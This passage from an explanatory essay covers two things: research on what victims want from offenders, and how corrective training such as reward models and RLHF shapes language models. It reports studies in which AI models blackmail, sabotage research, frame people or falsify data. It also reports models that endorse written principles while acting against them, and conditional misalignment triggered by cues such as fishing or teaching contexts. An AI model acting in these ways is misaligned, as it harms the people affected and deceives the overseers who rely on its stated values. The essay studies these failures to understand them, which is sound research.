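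The second experiment involved no revenge. The unfair partner either lost or gained course credit in a lottery, and participants were more satisfied by the loss than by the gain only if the partner also wrote that he had got what he deserved for being unfair. In the third, participants solved anagrams with a partner who contributed as much as they did and then proposed to keep most of the raffle tickets the pair had earned. Participants who punished this partner were more satisfied than those who did not, but only if the partner's message suggested that he understood the punishment. Participants chose whether to punish, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The experimenters controlled the messages, so the effect of the messages is better evidence. Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011), in *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?*, conclude that the comparative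 suffering hypothesis received only weak support and the understanding hypothesis much stronger support.

"Understanding" could mean two things here. An offender may understand that he lost his tickets because he was greedy, as a driver understands that he got a ticket for parking on a yellow line. Or he may understand that being greedy was wrong. Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), in *Get the Message*, tried to separate the two. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) gives the details of one of their three studies, in which undergraduates had two minutes to solve anagrams at 10 cents each. Each student's partner was a computer posing as a person. It always solved one anagram fewer and always asked to keep all the money. Most of the students could then reduce the partner's earnings, and those who did so received one of three responses:

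- The first group received no message.
- The second group received a message in which the partner noticed the cut, admitted being greedy and added "I don't see what was wrong with that".
- The third group received a message that began with the same admission, but in which the partner now saw what was wrong and said he shouldn't be such a jerk.

Only the third response made punishment satisfying. The second response and silence both left people as dissatisfied as those who had no chance to punish. The partner in the second message knows which behaviour brought the penalty and could avoid another penalty next time, but he has no sense that the behaviour was wrong apart from the penalty.

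The messages differed in other ways. The unrepentant partner adds that he always tries to get as much as he can, effectively warning that he will do it again. The repentant one insults himself, and some students may have found that more satisfying than his moral progress. So the experiment shows that people care about more than whether the offender connects the penalty with the act, but it does not separate a wish for him to understand the wrong from these other possible motives.

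A repentant message seems to satisfy victims both by making them feel powerful again and by showing that the offender has changed morally. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations in *Victims need more than power*, which reports six studies with 2,134 participants in total. Four used imagined scenarios, and two asked people to recall something that had happened to them. According to *Revenge enables reconciliation*, a summary by Fischer and colleagues for general readers, some scenarios separately varied whether the offender said he respected the victim and saw her as competent, and whether he said he understood his act was wrong and would not repeat it. Each message raised satisfaction and willingness to reconcile, but the message about wrongness had stronger effects. Among people recalling real events, feeling strong and respected was associated with satisfaction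 but not with willingness to reconcile, while seeing a moral change in the offender was associated with both.

The first of the six studies also distinguished between the two explanations. According to the article's supplemental materials, when the victim took no revenge, ratings of empowerment averaged 2.89 if the offender did not change morally and 2.96 if the offender did, a negligible difference. The recall studies are weaker evidence about causes, because people who have already made up with someone may remember that person as having changed. But together with the scenarios, they count against the suggestion that victims want understanding only as a kind of victory.

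These findings don't show that revenge is a good way to produce understanding. Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that he thinks revenge generally has a low chance of satisfying the person who takes it. One reason may be how offenders interpret the punishment. CORDIS's *Towards a more inclusive and effective paradigm for achieving criminal justice*, a summary of research that Gollwitzer discusses, reports that people who attributed their punishment to spite or self-interest became defensive and less willing to change. The experiments also don't show that people punish in order to feel satisfied. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes studies in which participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood. Satisfaction in these experiments is better read as a sign that people think justice has been done.

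### Victims of serious wrongs

The wrongs in these experiments were small. A student lost a few raffle tickets or some cents to a stranger in another room and could settle the matter within the hour. Nobody was afraid of the stranger or had to keep seeing him afterward.

Herman spoke at length with 18 women and 4 men who had suffered much worse, most of them victims of sexual or domestic violence, and asked what would set things right. Almost all wanted the offender to admit what he had done. But it mattered most to them that other people acknowledge the crime and the harm, and Herman found that a confession was neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Many wanted a confession mainly because they thought their families would accept no other proof. One woman whose father denied abusing her wanted him to confess in a way that the rest of the family could believe.

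The interviews support Hampton and Hieronymi more than they support the simple claim that victims want offenders to understand. The interviewees wanted their communities to condemn the offence, which would move the disgrace from them to the offender. Their most common goal was to expose the offender, and the next was safety for themselves and others. Only five clearly wanted the offender to suffer. Money mattered to some, particularly after long marriages to abusive men, but others valued it mainly as a public sign of guilt. One woman, settling her claim against the man who raped her, knew he was wealthy but asked him to give thirty dollars to a rape crisis centre, a reference to the thirty pieces of silver paid to Judas.

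The group divided roughly in half on apology. Some thought a sincere apology would be the most meaningful thing the offender could give them, and a man who fantasised about killing his wife's rapist was surprised to find himself saying that one might help. Others did not want an apology. One woman, whose brother had abused her, wanted to keep him at a distance. She expected that he would enjoy talking about the abuse and that an apology would pressure her to resume the relationship. Only five of the 22 mentioned forgiveness or reconciliation as a desirable goal.

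Herman found her interviewees through lawyers, victims' advocates and word of mouth, and most had college degrees, so the proportions may not hold for victims in general. But her results do show that some people with the most serious complaints do not demand understanding. They also show that some victims need to be believed, a need that did not arise in the laboratory experiments, where a student whose partner took the raffle tickets did not have to persuade anyone that it happened.

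Many of the interviewees also worried that an offender could fake his understanding. One woman heard the man who raped her tell the court he would give his life to take it back, and later learned that he was trying to overturn his guilty plea. She then withdrew any credit she had given him. Another woman visited her brother in prison after he had admitted abusing a niece. He cried, said he had done wrong and promised to make up for it, but he still seemed to think it was the victim's fault. She thought he had learned what to say but had no empathy for the child. Only five of the 22 interviewees had received an apology they considered genuine and satisfactory.

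The experiments cannot show how people detect such fakes, because every message in Funk's anagram study was a fake. A computer sent the words "now see what's wrong with that", and they satisfied students who believed a person had written them. Satisfaction therefore depends on what the victim believes about the offender's understanding, and that belief can be false. Victims may still want more than the belief. If the experimenters had told a student halfway through that the repentant partner was a script, the student would probably have felt cheated, much as the woman did when she learned of the appeal. The Princeton researchers say it is an open question when people see a change of attitude as authentic.

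Restorative justice gives victims a chance to judge for themselves whether the offender understands the wrong. Its practices aim to repair the damage a crime has done, mostly through communication between victim and offender. Batchelor (2022), in *Separating the deed from the done to*, concludes that at least some victims benefit from such communication at least some of the time, and notes research in which some were more satisfied with a meeting than with conventional justice. She considers a woman whose father is willing to apologise for abusing her but cannot explain why he did it. Batchelor writes that little evidence would help this woman predict how the nature of the offence, her relationship with her father or his inability to explain would affect her experience. An apology without an explanation might leave her doubting that he understood what he was apologising for.

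High satisfaction after a meeting is also hard to interpret if victims choose whether to attend, because those who expect it to go badly, like the woman who wanted to keep her brother at a distance, will stay away. Randomly assigning willing victims to meet their offenders or not would remove this difference between the groups. But even then, a better result might not come from acknowledgement of the wrong, because victims at a good meeting may also get an answer to a question, an offer of repair and some reassurance about safety. Herman adds that restorative justice developed mainly around non-violent property crime, where the community readily takes the victim's side. She argues that in cases of sexual and domestic violence, the community often shames the victim, and the first task is to welcome her back.

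### Understanding and the risk of repetition

A victim may want the offender to understand the wrong as an end in itself. She may also want this because someone who sees that an act was wrong seems less likely to repeat it. If she wanted only to prevent a repeat, a reliable lock or a good filter would serve just as well.

The experiments do not distinguish between these reasons. In the studies by Fischer and colleagues, the offender's message included both an admission that the act was wrong and a promise not to repeat it. The repentant message in Funk's study implied a similar promise. The participants had little personal stake in the partner's future conduct, since the game was over and the partner was a stranger, which is some evidence that they valued more than the promise. But they may have cared about the next person to play with him, as Herman's interviewees cared about the offender's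 possible future victims.

In a better experiment, the experimenters would tell participants that the computer will divide all winnings equally from now on, so the partner cannot be unfair to anyone again. One partner would then write that he sees what was wrong with taking everything, and another that he still sees nothing wrong with it. If participants were equally content with both messages, they had wanted understanding only as protection against further unfairness. If they still preferred the first, they wanted it for some reason besides protection.

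Ordinary life sometimes comes close to this experiment. One woman in Herman's study described a conversation with her abusive father shortly before he died. He told her he had never known what she was going through, and the look on his face made her believe him. Herman counts this among the ambiguous expressions of regret that people chose to interpret favourably. It still mattered to the daughter, although her father had little time left to harm anyone. He also told her he had stopped drinking, which she had wanted for years. That change came too late to do her much practical good, but she may have valued it as a further sign that he had understood something.

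The two reasons may also be hard to separate in principle. In Strawson's account of asking forgiveness, the offender acknowledges what was wrong with his attitude *and* repudiates it for the future. Suppose the partner in the anagram game had written that he now saw what was wrong with taking everything and would do the same tomorrow. Most people would conclude that he hadn't seen it, or that he saw it and didn't care. On this view, a resolve to act differently is both part of the acknowledgement victims want and evidence about their safety. But a person can resolve to act differently without acknowledging the wrong, for reasons that have nothing to do with the victim, such as avoiding another penalty.

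What victims want is a separate question from what justifies the practice of demanding it. Strawson argues that defending blame and punishment only by their success in regulating behaviour leaves out what these practices mean to the people involved. McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads Strawson's own position as partly consequentialist, meaning that it defends our practices of holding people responsible partly by their results. These views are compatible with a victim wanting understanding for its own sake, just as parents love their children for their own sake even though children do better when they are loved. The woman at the clinic might likewise want an honest letter from the manager about what the call did to her, even if the clinic were closing at the end of the month and would take no more calls.

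## What a correction changes inside a model

Besides writing to the woman, the clinic could have its assistant corrected so that it stops telling employers about appointments. Corrective learning is any change in a learner caused by feedback that marks its behaviour as better or worse. In a language model, the feedback changes adjustable numbers called weights. Developers can use a judgement about an answer to change the weights in several ways, and a standard one begins by comparing answers.

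### From a comparison to a score

Suppose the developers give the assistant the employer's question and collect two answers. Answer A is that the clinic doesn't discuss its patients. Answer B is that the woman will see the psychiatrist on Thursday. A rater, either a person or another language model, prefers A.

Developers collect many thousands of such choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that gives each answer a single number as its score. Developers fit the scores so that

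$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, which gives a probability of about 73% that a rater prefers A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

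Training fits the scores by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded choices. With the scores above, this quantity is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so the reward model changes more when the rater chose the response it had scored lower.

The difference between two scores reflects how reliably raters prefer one answer, which may have little to do with how bad the other answer is. Suppose 99 raters in 100 prefer a letter with the street name spelt correctly, since nobody has a reason to prefer the misspelling, but only 73 in 100 prefer answer A, because the others find it unhelpful. The fitted difference would be about 4.6 for the spelling and 1 for the disclosure. Developers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, but the result is still a position on a single scale. *Structure from Strategic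 Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the formula can represent only transitive preferences, so anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z.

### From a score to a changed model

In the next stage, the assistant answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual aim is to find the model $\pi$ that makes the following as large as possible:

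$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $r(x, y)$ is the score of $y$ as an answer to $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and the model's answers to them. $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to all its possible answers to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. Developers choose the positive number $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

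They include this second term because the reward model only roughly approximates what people want. A model trained only to maximize the reward model's score tends to produce bad answers that score well.

Suppose the assistant discloses the appointment in 40 of every 100 such calls, and disclosing scores −1 while declining scores 0. The best trade-off then reweights the old probabilities by the scores, which multiplies the odds of disclosure by $e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the disclosure rate falls from 40% to about 20%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it falls to about 1%.

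Researchers first developed this procedure for other tasks. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons to train agents to play Atari games. In 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the procedure to train InstructGPT, a general assistant, with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Lambert describes the procedure as one part of what is now a longer process. As of 2026, the leading companies train their models in many rounds, and much of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

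The reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer. If the assistant greets the employer, tells him the opening hours and then mentions the psychiatrist, the penalty also falls on the greeting and the opening hours. This largely evens out over many calls, because greetings also occur in good answers. Some reward models instead score each step of reasoning. Their scores help locate a fault, but a −1 on the third step still doesn't show what was wrong with it.

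### One correction, several lessons

A real assistant may have billions of weights, but a toy version with two is enough to show what a correction leaves open. Suppose the toy assistant's decision depends on two features of a call. The feature $x_1$ is 1 if disclosure would break one of the clinic's rules and 0 if not, and $x_2$ is 1 if disclosure would expose a person and 0 if not. Each feature has a weight, and

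$$P(\text{disclose}) = \sigma(-0.405 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

Both weights start at 0, and the constant −0.405 stays fixed. When the employer calls, both features are present, and the probability of disclosure is $\sigma(-0.405)$, or 0.40. The assistant discloses and receives a reward of −1. A basic training rule then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, R \, (1 - p) \, x_i$$

where $R$ is the reward, $p$ is the probability that the assistant had given to what it did, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, each weight changes by $1 \times (-1) \times 0.6 \times 1$, so both fall by 0.6. (The toy leaves out the $\beta$ term.)

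If the employer calls again, the probability of disclosure is now $\sigma(-1.605)$, or about 0.17. The correction has also changed what the assistant does in calls that nobody has marked. Suppose a neighbour asks whether the woman was the person crying in the waiting room, and the clinic's handbook has no rule about this. Answering would expose her without breaking a rule, and the probability that the assistant answers has dropped to about 0.27. Or suppose the handbook forbids confirming appointments to employers, but the woman has asked the clinic to confirm hers. Confirming it would break a rule without exposing anyone, and the probability that the assistant confirms it has also dropped to about 0.27. The assistant now avoids breaking rules and exposing people equally, because the two went together in the only case it learned from.

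Two further corrections would separate them. The clinic could penalise the assistant for answering the neighbour and reward it with +1 for confirming the appointment as the woman asked. A clinic that cared only about its handbook might do the opposite. Each correction changes one weight by about 0.73, giving the following probabilities of disclosure.

| Call | At the start | After the first correction | After follow-ups that protect people | After follow-ups that protect rules |
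|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer asks (rule broken, person exposed) | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Neighbour asks (person exposed, no rule broken) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Woman wants it confirmed (rule broken, nobody exposed) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

In the top row, the last three columns are identical, so a manager who tested the assistant only on calls like the original one could not tell whether it had learned to protect patients, to obey the handbook, or some of each.

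Real calls have far more than two features. The employer's call also involved the word "psychiatrist", a man's voice and a request about a work schedule, and the model could link a penalty to any of these. Further cases can separate only the features that somebody thinks to vary. The companies that train these systems know about this problem. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the models depart from it. One is that a model can give the right answers in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations.

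### What the model brings to the correction

The toy assistant already had a feature for exposing a person before the correction, and the reward of −1 changed only what the assistant did with that feature. The assistant could therefore have learned something about the woman, even though the reward doesn't record who was wronged or why.

Something similar may be true of real models. In Lambert's comparison, a traditional reinforcement learning system starts with random weights and has to learn everything from its rewards. An assistant starts from a model that has already learned from text about secrets, gossip, employers and doctors. If a manager shakes his head at a new receptionist after such a call, the gesture gives her as little information as −1 would, but she may still work out what was wrong because she already knows what it is to have a confidence betrayed.

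In the toy rule, each weight changes in proportion to the strength of its feature, so earlier learning can affect what the assistant learns from a penalty. Suppose the assistant has read thousands of stories about betrayed confidences but has hardly seen the clinic's handbook, so that the feature for exposing a person has a strength of 2 and the feature for breaking a rule has a strength of only 0.5. After the same single penalty, the probability of disclosure falls to 0.06 in the neighbour's call, where a person is exposed, but only to 0.36 in the call where just a rule is broken. If the strengths were reversed, the assistant would mostly learn to follow the handbook.

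A model trained on a poor signal can therefore still understand a wrong well, though the signal doesn't guarantee it. Even if a model has a concept of exposing someone, it may link a correction to something else. Finding out whether today's models have the relevant concepts requires testing the models themselves.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a finished assistant comes from the earlier training on text. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from that training, and later corrections mainly teach it a style of answering. Lambert rejects the hypothesis, pointing out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a model's scores on a wide range of reasoning tests. He thinks a small amount of later training does mostly draw out existing abilities, but that this becomes less true as companies devote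 more computing power to reinforcement learning. If he is right, it may matter more that the training signal carries so little information, because more of a model's behavior will depend on that signal.

### Adding reasons to the signal

A rater who prefers one answer to another usually has a reason, but the comparison records only the preference. One remedy is to ask for the reason. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method for turning the reasons and values people state in their own words into a constitution, a list of principles for a model. Survey participants strongly preferred this constitution to one produced by an earlier method. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard tests, but the model trained on the new one put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

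Writing a principle down doesn't guarantee that it reaches the model. In the first version of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compared answers using written principles, and its choices replaced human ones. OpenAI points out that methods of this type use only the resulting labels in training, so the model being trained doesn't receive the knowledge contained in the principles. If an answer violated a principle, the assistant would receive a numerical penalty without the principle behind it.

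*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to teach a model the principles themselves. The researchers gave a model a prompt together with the relevant section of the company's safety policy, and had it reason in writing about how the policy applied before answering. A second model, also given the policy, judged the results, and the researchers kept the best. They then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer, so that it would learn to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the judge was given the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might have encouraged the model to reason deceptively.

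Training a model to reproduce text gives it much more information than a score does, because the model has to predict every word. Suppose the training text for the employer's call includes the sentence "The handbook doesn't cover this, but it is her appointment and she hasn't agreed to tell him." Making this sentence more likely ties the refusal to whether she has agreed and separates it from the handbook. If the model connects the sentence with its own behavior, this one example could replace the two follow-up corrections in the toy.

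Anthropic relies heavily on explanation in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026. The previous version was a list of separate principles. The company now thinks that models need to understand the reasons for the behaviour it wants in order to show good judgement in new situations, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes matters. Claude models use the constitution to write training material, including conversations to which it applies and rankings of possible answers, so it shapes both what later models read and how their answers are scored. Anthropic writes the constitution primarily for the model, whereas OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people and uses it as a target for training and testing.

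A model might also learn to reason from whatever principles it is given. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against each principle and revises it. The researchers then test the model on principles that were not in the pool. This training is relevant to Hills's requirement that someone who understands a wrong can apply the reason to new cases. But a model that can apply any constitution would presumably also apply one that lets employers hear everything, so its skill with principles would not show that it took the patient's claim as a reason of its own.

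### How well written reasons work

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that reasons add something to examples of good behavior. The researchers tested Anthropic's models on invented dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses using instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and trained the model on those responses without the instructions. The rate fell to about 3%, although the assistant had behaved well in both sets of examples.

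The two sets differ most obviously in their reasons, but the content of those reasons matters. The most effective instructions described an assistant that is deeply opposed to deception and to departing from established rules, and that leaves final decisions to humans. In one published response, the assistant declines to alter performance data because doing so would break rules and falsify records, and because, according to a company email, it could lead to termination. None of these reasons refers to anyone the act would wrong. In the toy's terms, training on such responses could strengthen the weight on breaking a rule.

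Kutasov and colleagues achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by using a quite different set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. After this training, a model that considered blackmailing a man called Kyle over an affair rejected the idea partly because it would violate his privacy and manipulate him through threats. That reasoning comes closer to seeing who would be wronged. When the researchers did not rewrite the advice to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%, so the content of the explanations evidently mattered.

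Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary examples can also override written principles. In their invented scenario, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews, either by following a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the fewest runs, or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on many documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on many documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both models then learned from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the price always favoured the same crew, so the examples fitted either lesson, as in the employer's call. When the charter and the price later favoured different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

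So what the models had read determined what they learned from ambiguous examples, much as the strength of a feature did in the toy. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the model trained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time. It still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, models quoted phrases from the charter in their reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

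These experiments used a simple invented task and mostly a single training run for each condition, and the researchers expect that the leading companies have better methods. The results are also compatible with Anthropic's, because reasons seem to work best when the rewards favour the behaviour they support. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of reading about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, but their rewards were aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to favour the same behaviour as the documents. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if cheating were rewarded. Baines and colleagues likewise found that written principles helped when the later examples demonstrated all the intended rules.

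A clinic could easily break that agreement by accident. If it trains its assistant partly on callers' satisfaction ratings, and an employer gives five stars to a call that revealed an employee's appointment with a psychiatrist, the rating rewards the disclosure. The assistant might then learn to disclose appointments while still explaining very well why they are private.

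## What learners take from being corrected

The fact that a model learns from penalties doesn't show that it can never understand a wrong. A receptionist who now keeps patients' secrets out of respect for them may, as a boy, have left his sister's diary alone only because his mother would shout at him. But something must have turned his fear of being shouted at into respect for his sister, and a model may have nothing that could do the same.

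### Aristotle on learning by doing

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we become just by performing just acts, but also that a just person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. A child who shares her toys to avoid being sent to her room is not choosing to share for its own sake, and it isn't obvious how doing it again would help her become just. Habituation works on a part of the soul that lacks reason, so, as the philosopher Robin Smith (1988) points out, one might suppose that it involves no knowledge.

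Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, argues that it does. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between "the that", which is knowing that certain actions are just or noble, and "the because", which is also understanding why. Parents tell a child that it is just to share. By sharing, and coming to enjoy it, she finds out for herself that they were right. She can then say she has learned that it is just to share, and mean more than that she was taught to say so. She is between Eleanor, who took Mary's word that eating meat is wrong, and Mary, who could say why. For Aristotle she doesn't yet have the virtue, which requires practical wisdom, but she has what she needs to benefit from an explanation. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle meant his lectures for people like her, who already want to act well and need to understand better what to do and why.

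On this reading, the child learns mainly through enjoyment. She has to enjoy sharing because it is just, rather than because the other child will lend her his bicycle. But a child who doesn't yet care about justice can hardly enjoy an act for being just, so the enjoyment seems to require the attitude it is supposed to produce. Aristotle also admits that many virtuous acts, such as standing firm in battle, are unpleasant. Some readers therefore think that people learn more from pain. They point out that Aristotle says most people avoid bad acts from fear of punishment rather than from shame. On their reading, some of these people come to feel ashamed of what they once only feared to do, learn from the shame which acts are bad, and later regret such acts without prompting.

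On both readings, a learner can start with rewards and punishments and end up caring about the acts themselves, but her feelings have to change along the way.

### Pointing to the person who was hurt

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents correct a child who has hurt someone. In *power assertion*, the parent uses their power over the child, for example by making threats, using force or taking away a privilege. In *love withdrawal*, the parent turns cold or refuses to speak to the child. In *induction*, the parent points out the effect on the victim, as in "You pushed him, and now he's crying." A reward of −1 in AI training resembles power assertion, but without the facial expression and tone of voice that come with a parent's punishment.

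In Hoffman's account of induction, the parent needs to apply some pressure, or the child will not listen. Too much pressure makes the child afraid or angry, so he thinks about his parent and his own troubles. With a moderate amount, the parent can direct his attention to the other child, who is crying. Children tend to feel some distress at another person's distress, and when the parent adds that *he* caused it, the feeling becomes guilt. After many such episodes, he remembers the link between what he did and how the other child felt but forgets who pointed it out, so the thought seems to be his own.

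Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported some of the early evidence in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967). They compared the discipline that seventh-graders had received with measures such as guilt, willingness to accept responsibility and consideration for others. Middle-class children whose mothers often used induction tended to do better on these measures, and those whose mothers often asserted power tended to do worse. They found little such pattern for fathers or for working-class children. These results are correlations, so it may be that parents reason more with children who already listen.

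Jonathan Freedman (1965) ran an experiment that avoids this problem, although it had no victim. He told boys not to play with an attractive toy robot and added either a mild threat or a severe one. Nearly all of them obeyed while the threat applied. Some weeks later, a different experimenter let each boy play with whatever he liked. About two-thirds of the boys who had heard the severe threat now played with the robot, compared with fewer than a third of those who had heard the mild one. So the boys had learned different lessons from two corrections that worked equally well at first. But playing with the robot would have hurt nobody, so the boys who heard the mild threat learned only to leave it alone.

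Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues (1979) found that toddlers who had upset someone were more likely to try to make amends if their mothers explained the other person's distress with strong feeling. Calm explanations seemed to do little, which suggests that induction depends on more than the content of the explanation.

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow, in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (1994), criticised the practice of ranking discipline techniques. "Reasoning" covers many things, and parents usually combine it with other methods. The same technique can also have different effects depending on the misdeed, the child and the parent. They proposed looking instead at whether the child perceives the parent's message accurately and then whether he accepts it. Acceptance depends on whether the correction seems fair to him, whether the relationship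 gives him a reason to go along with it, and whether the value comes to feel like his own. A raised voice might help him perceive the message, by showing that the matter is serious, but make him less likely to accept it. On their account, induction may still work well, but parents cannot rely on it alone to produce an internal standard.

### Whether the starting point settles the matter

The same correction can teach different learners different things. Two boys may get the same scolding for reading a sister's diary, and one may learn to respect his sister while the other learns to avoid getting caught. Such cases count against the argument, sometimes made by sceptics about AI, that a system trained on rewards can learn only to pursue rewards.

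The natural reply is that the first boy had more than the scolding to learn from. His sister's tears upset him, he wanted his mother to think well of him, and he remembered how he felt when someone read *his* letters. The scolding relied on feelings and relationships he already had. Without them, he might have learned only to avoid scoldings. As far as anyone knows, a language model starts training without distress or affection, so its developers can take little reassurance from how well children turn out.

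This reply shows that penalties rarely teach morality by themselves, but not what happens when a learner brings something else to the correction. The text that models learn from contains many descriptions of tears, trust and betrayal, so a model may have the content of a parent's explanation without the feelings that make a child care about it. Experiments can partly answer whether that content affects what the model learns. Researchers can train a model twice on the same behaviour, changing only what the behaviour means, and see whether the model acts differently in other situations.

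### The same code, with and without a request

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security weakness without telling the user. When the researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. It gave bad answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with what a model's developers and users want. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

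Betley and colleagues then kept the assistant's code the same but changed the users' messages to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model trained on these examples showed no broad misbehaviour, so the code alone could not have caused the earlier misbehaviour. They suggested that the original examples imply a malicious assistant, whereas the teaching examples make sense without one. In Strawson's example of the trodden hand, the injury likewise stays the same while the attitude behind it changes.

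One explanation is that the model responds to the moral meaning of the act. Secretly adding a weakness to someone's program wrongs that person, while supplying one for a class wrongs nobody, so only the original examples teach the model to wrong people. Another explanation is that the model follows associations in text. Stories about people who plant flaws in software tend to contain other kinds of bad behaviour, so making one kind more likely makes the others more likely too. Text in which teachers request such flaws tends to contain less bad behaviour.

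These explanations make different predictions. If models respond to moral meaning, bad behaviour should spread from acts that wrong someone, even respectable-looking ones, but not from harmless acts. If models follow associations, it could spread from anything that text links to bad characters. A phrase could also trigger it merely by resembling the training examples.

The results of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* do not clearly favour either explanation. They show that a model can learn the narrow bad task alone, but that general bad behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. This helps explain why the bad behaviour spreads, which surveyed experts had failed to predict. But a model might form a general category of bad conduct either by grasping what the acts have in common or by learning which kinds of behaviour appear together.

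Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later returned to the teaching examples in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on these examples and confirmed that it answered ordinary questions well. They then placed the same questions inside a message about preparing class materials, with a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes only. The model now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. In one published example, it answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no such answers in either format. The researchers found no clear effect in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

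If GPT-4.1 had learned from these examples that supplying flawed code for a class wrongs nobody, a message about a class should not have made it misbehave. An association is a simpler explanation, because training had linked the language of teaching and legitimate purposes with flawed answers. But the teaching request still prevented nearly all the misbehaviour on ordinary questions, so the model had not ignored it.

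In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were harmless otherwise. When one in five of the training recipes was poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who said he was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when he said he was bored on a fishing trip. The bad behaviour had spread well beyond recipes, so the model had learned something quite general about bad conduct, but it had tied this to fish, a cue that has nothing to do with why poisoning is wrong.

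### Unpopular tastes

Training on harmless examples offers a more direct test. Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer open questions about taste by saying it liked music, buildings and atmospheres that most people dislike. These answers neither disobeyed nor wronged anyone. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, produced notably fewer misaligned answers, and Woodruff found the same pattern in an open model, Qwen2.5-32B. The experiment grew out of an observation that models with emergent misalignment tend to prefer unpopular things, so the link seems to run in both directions.

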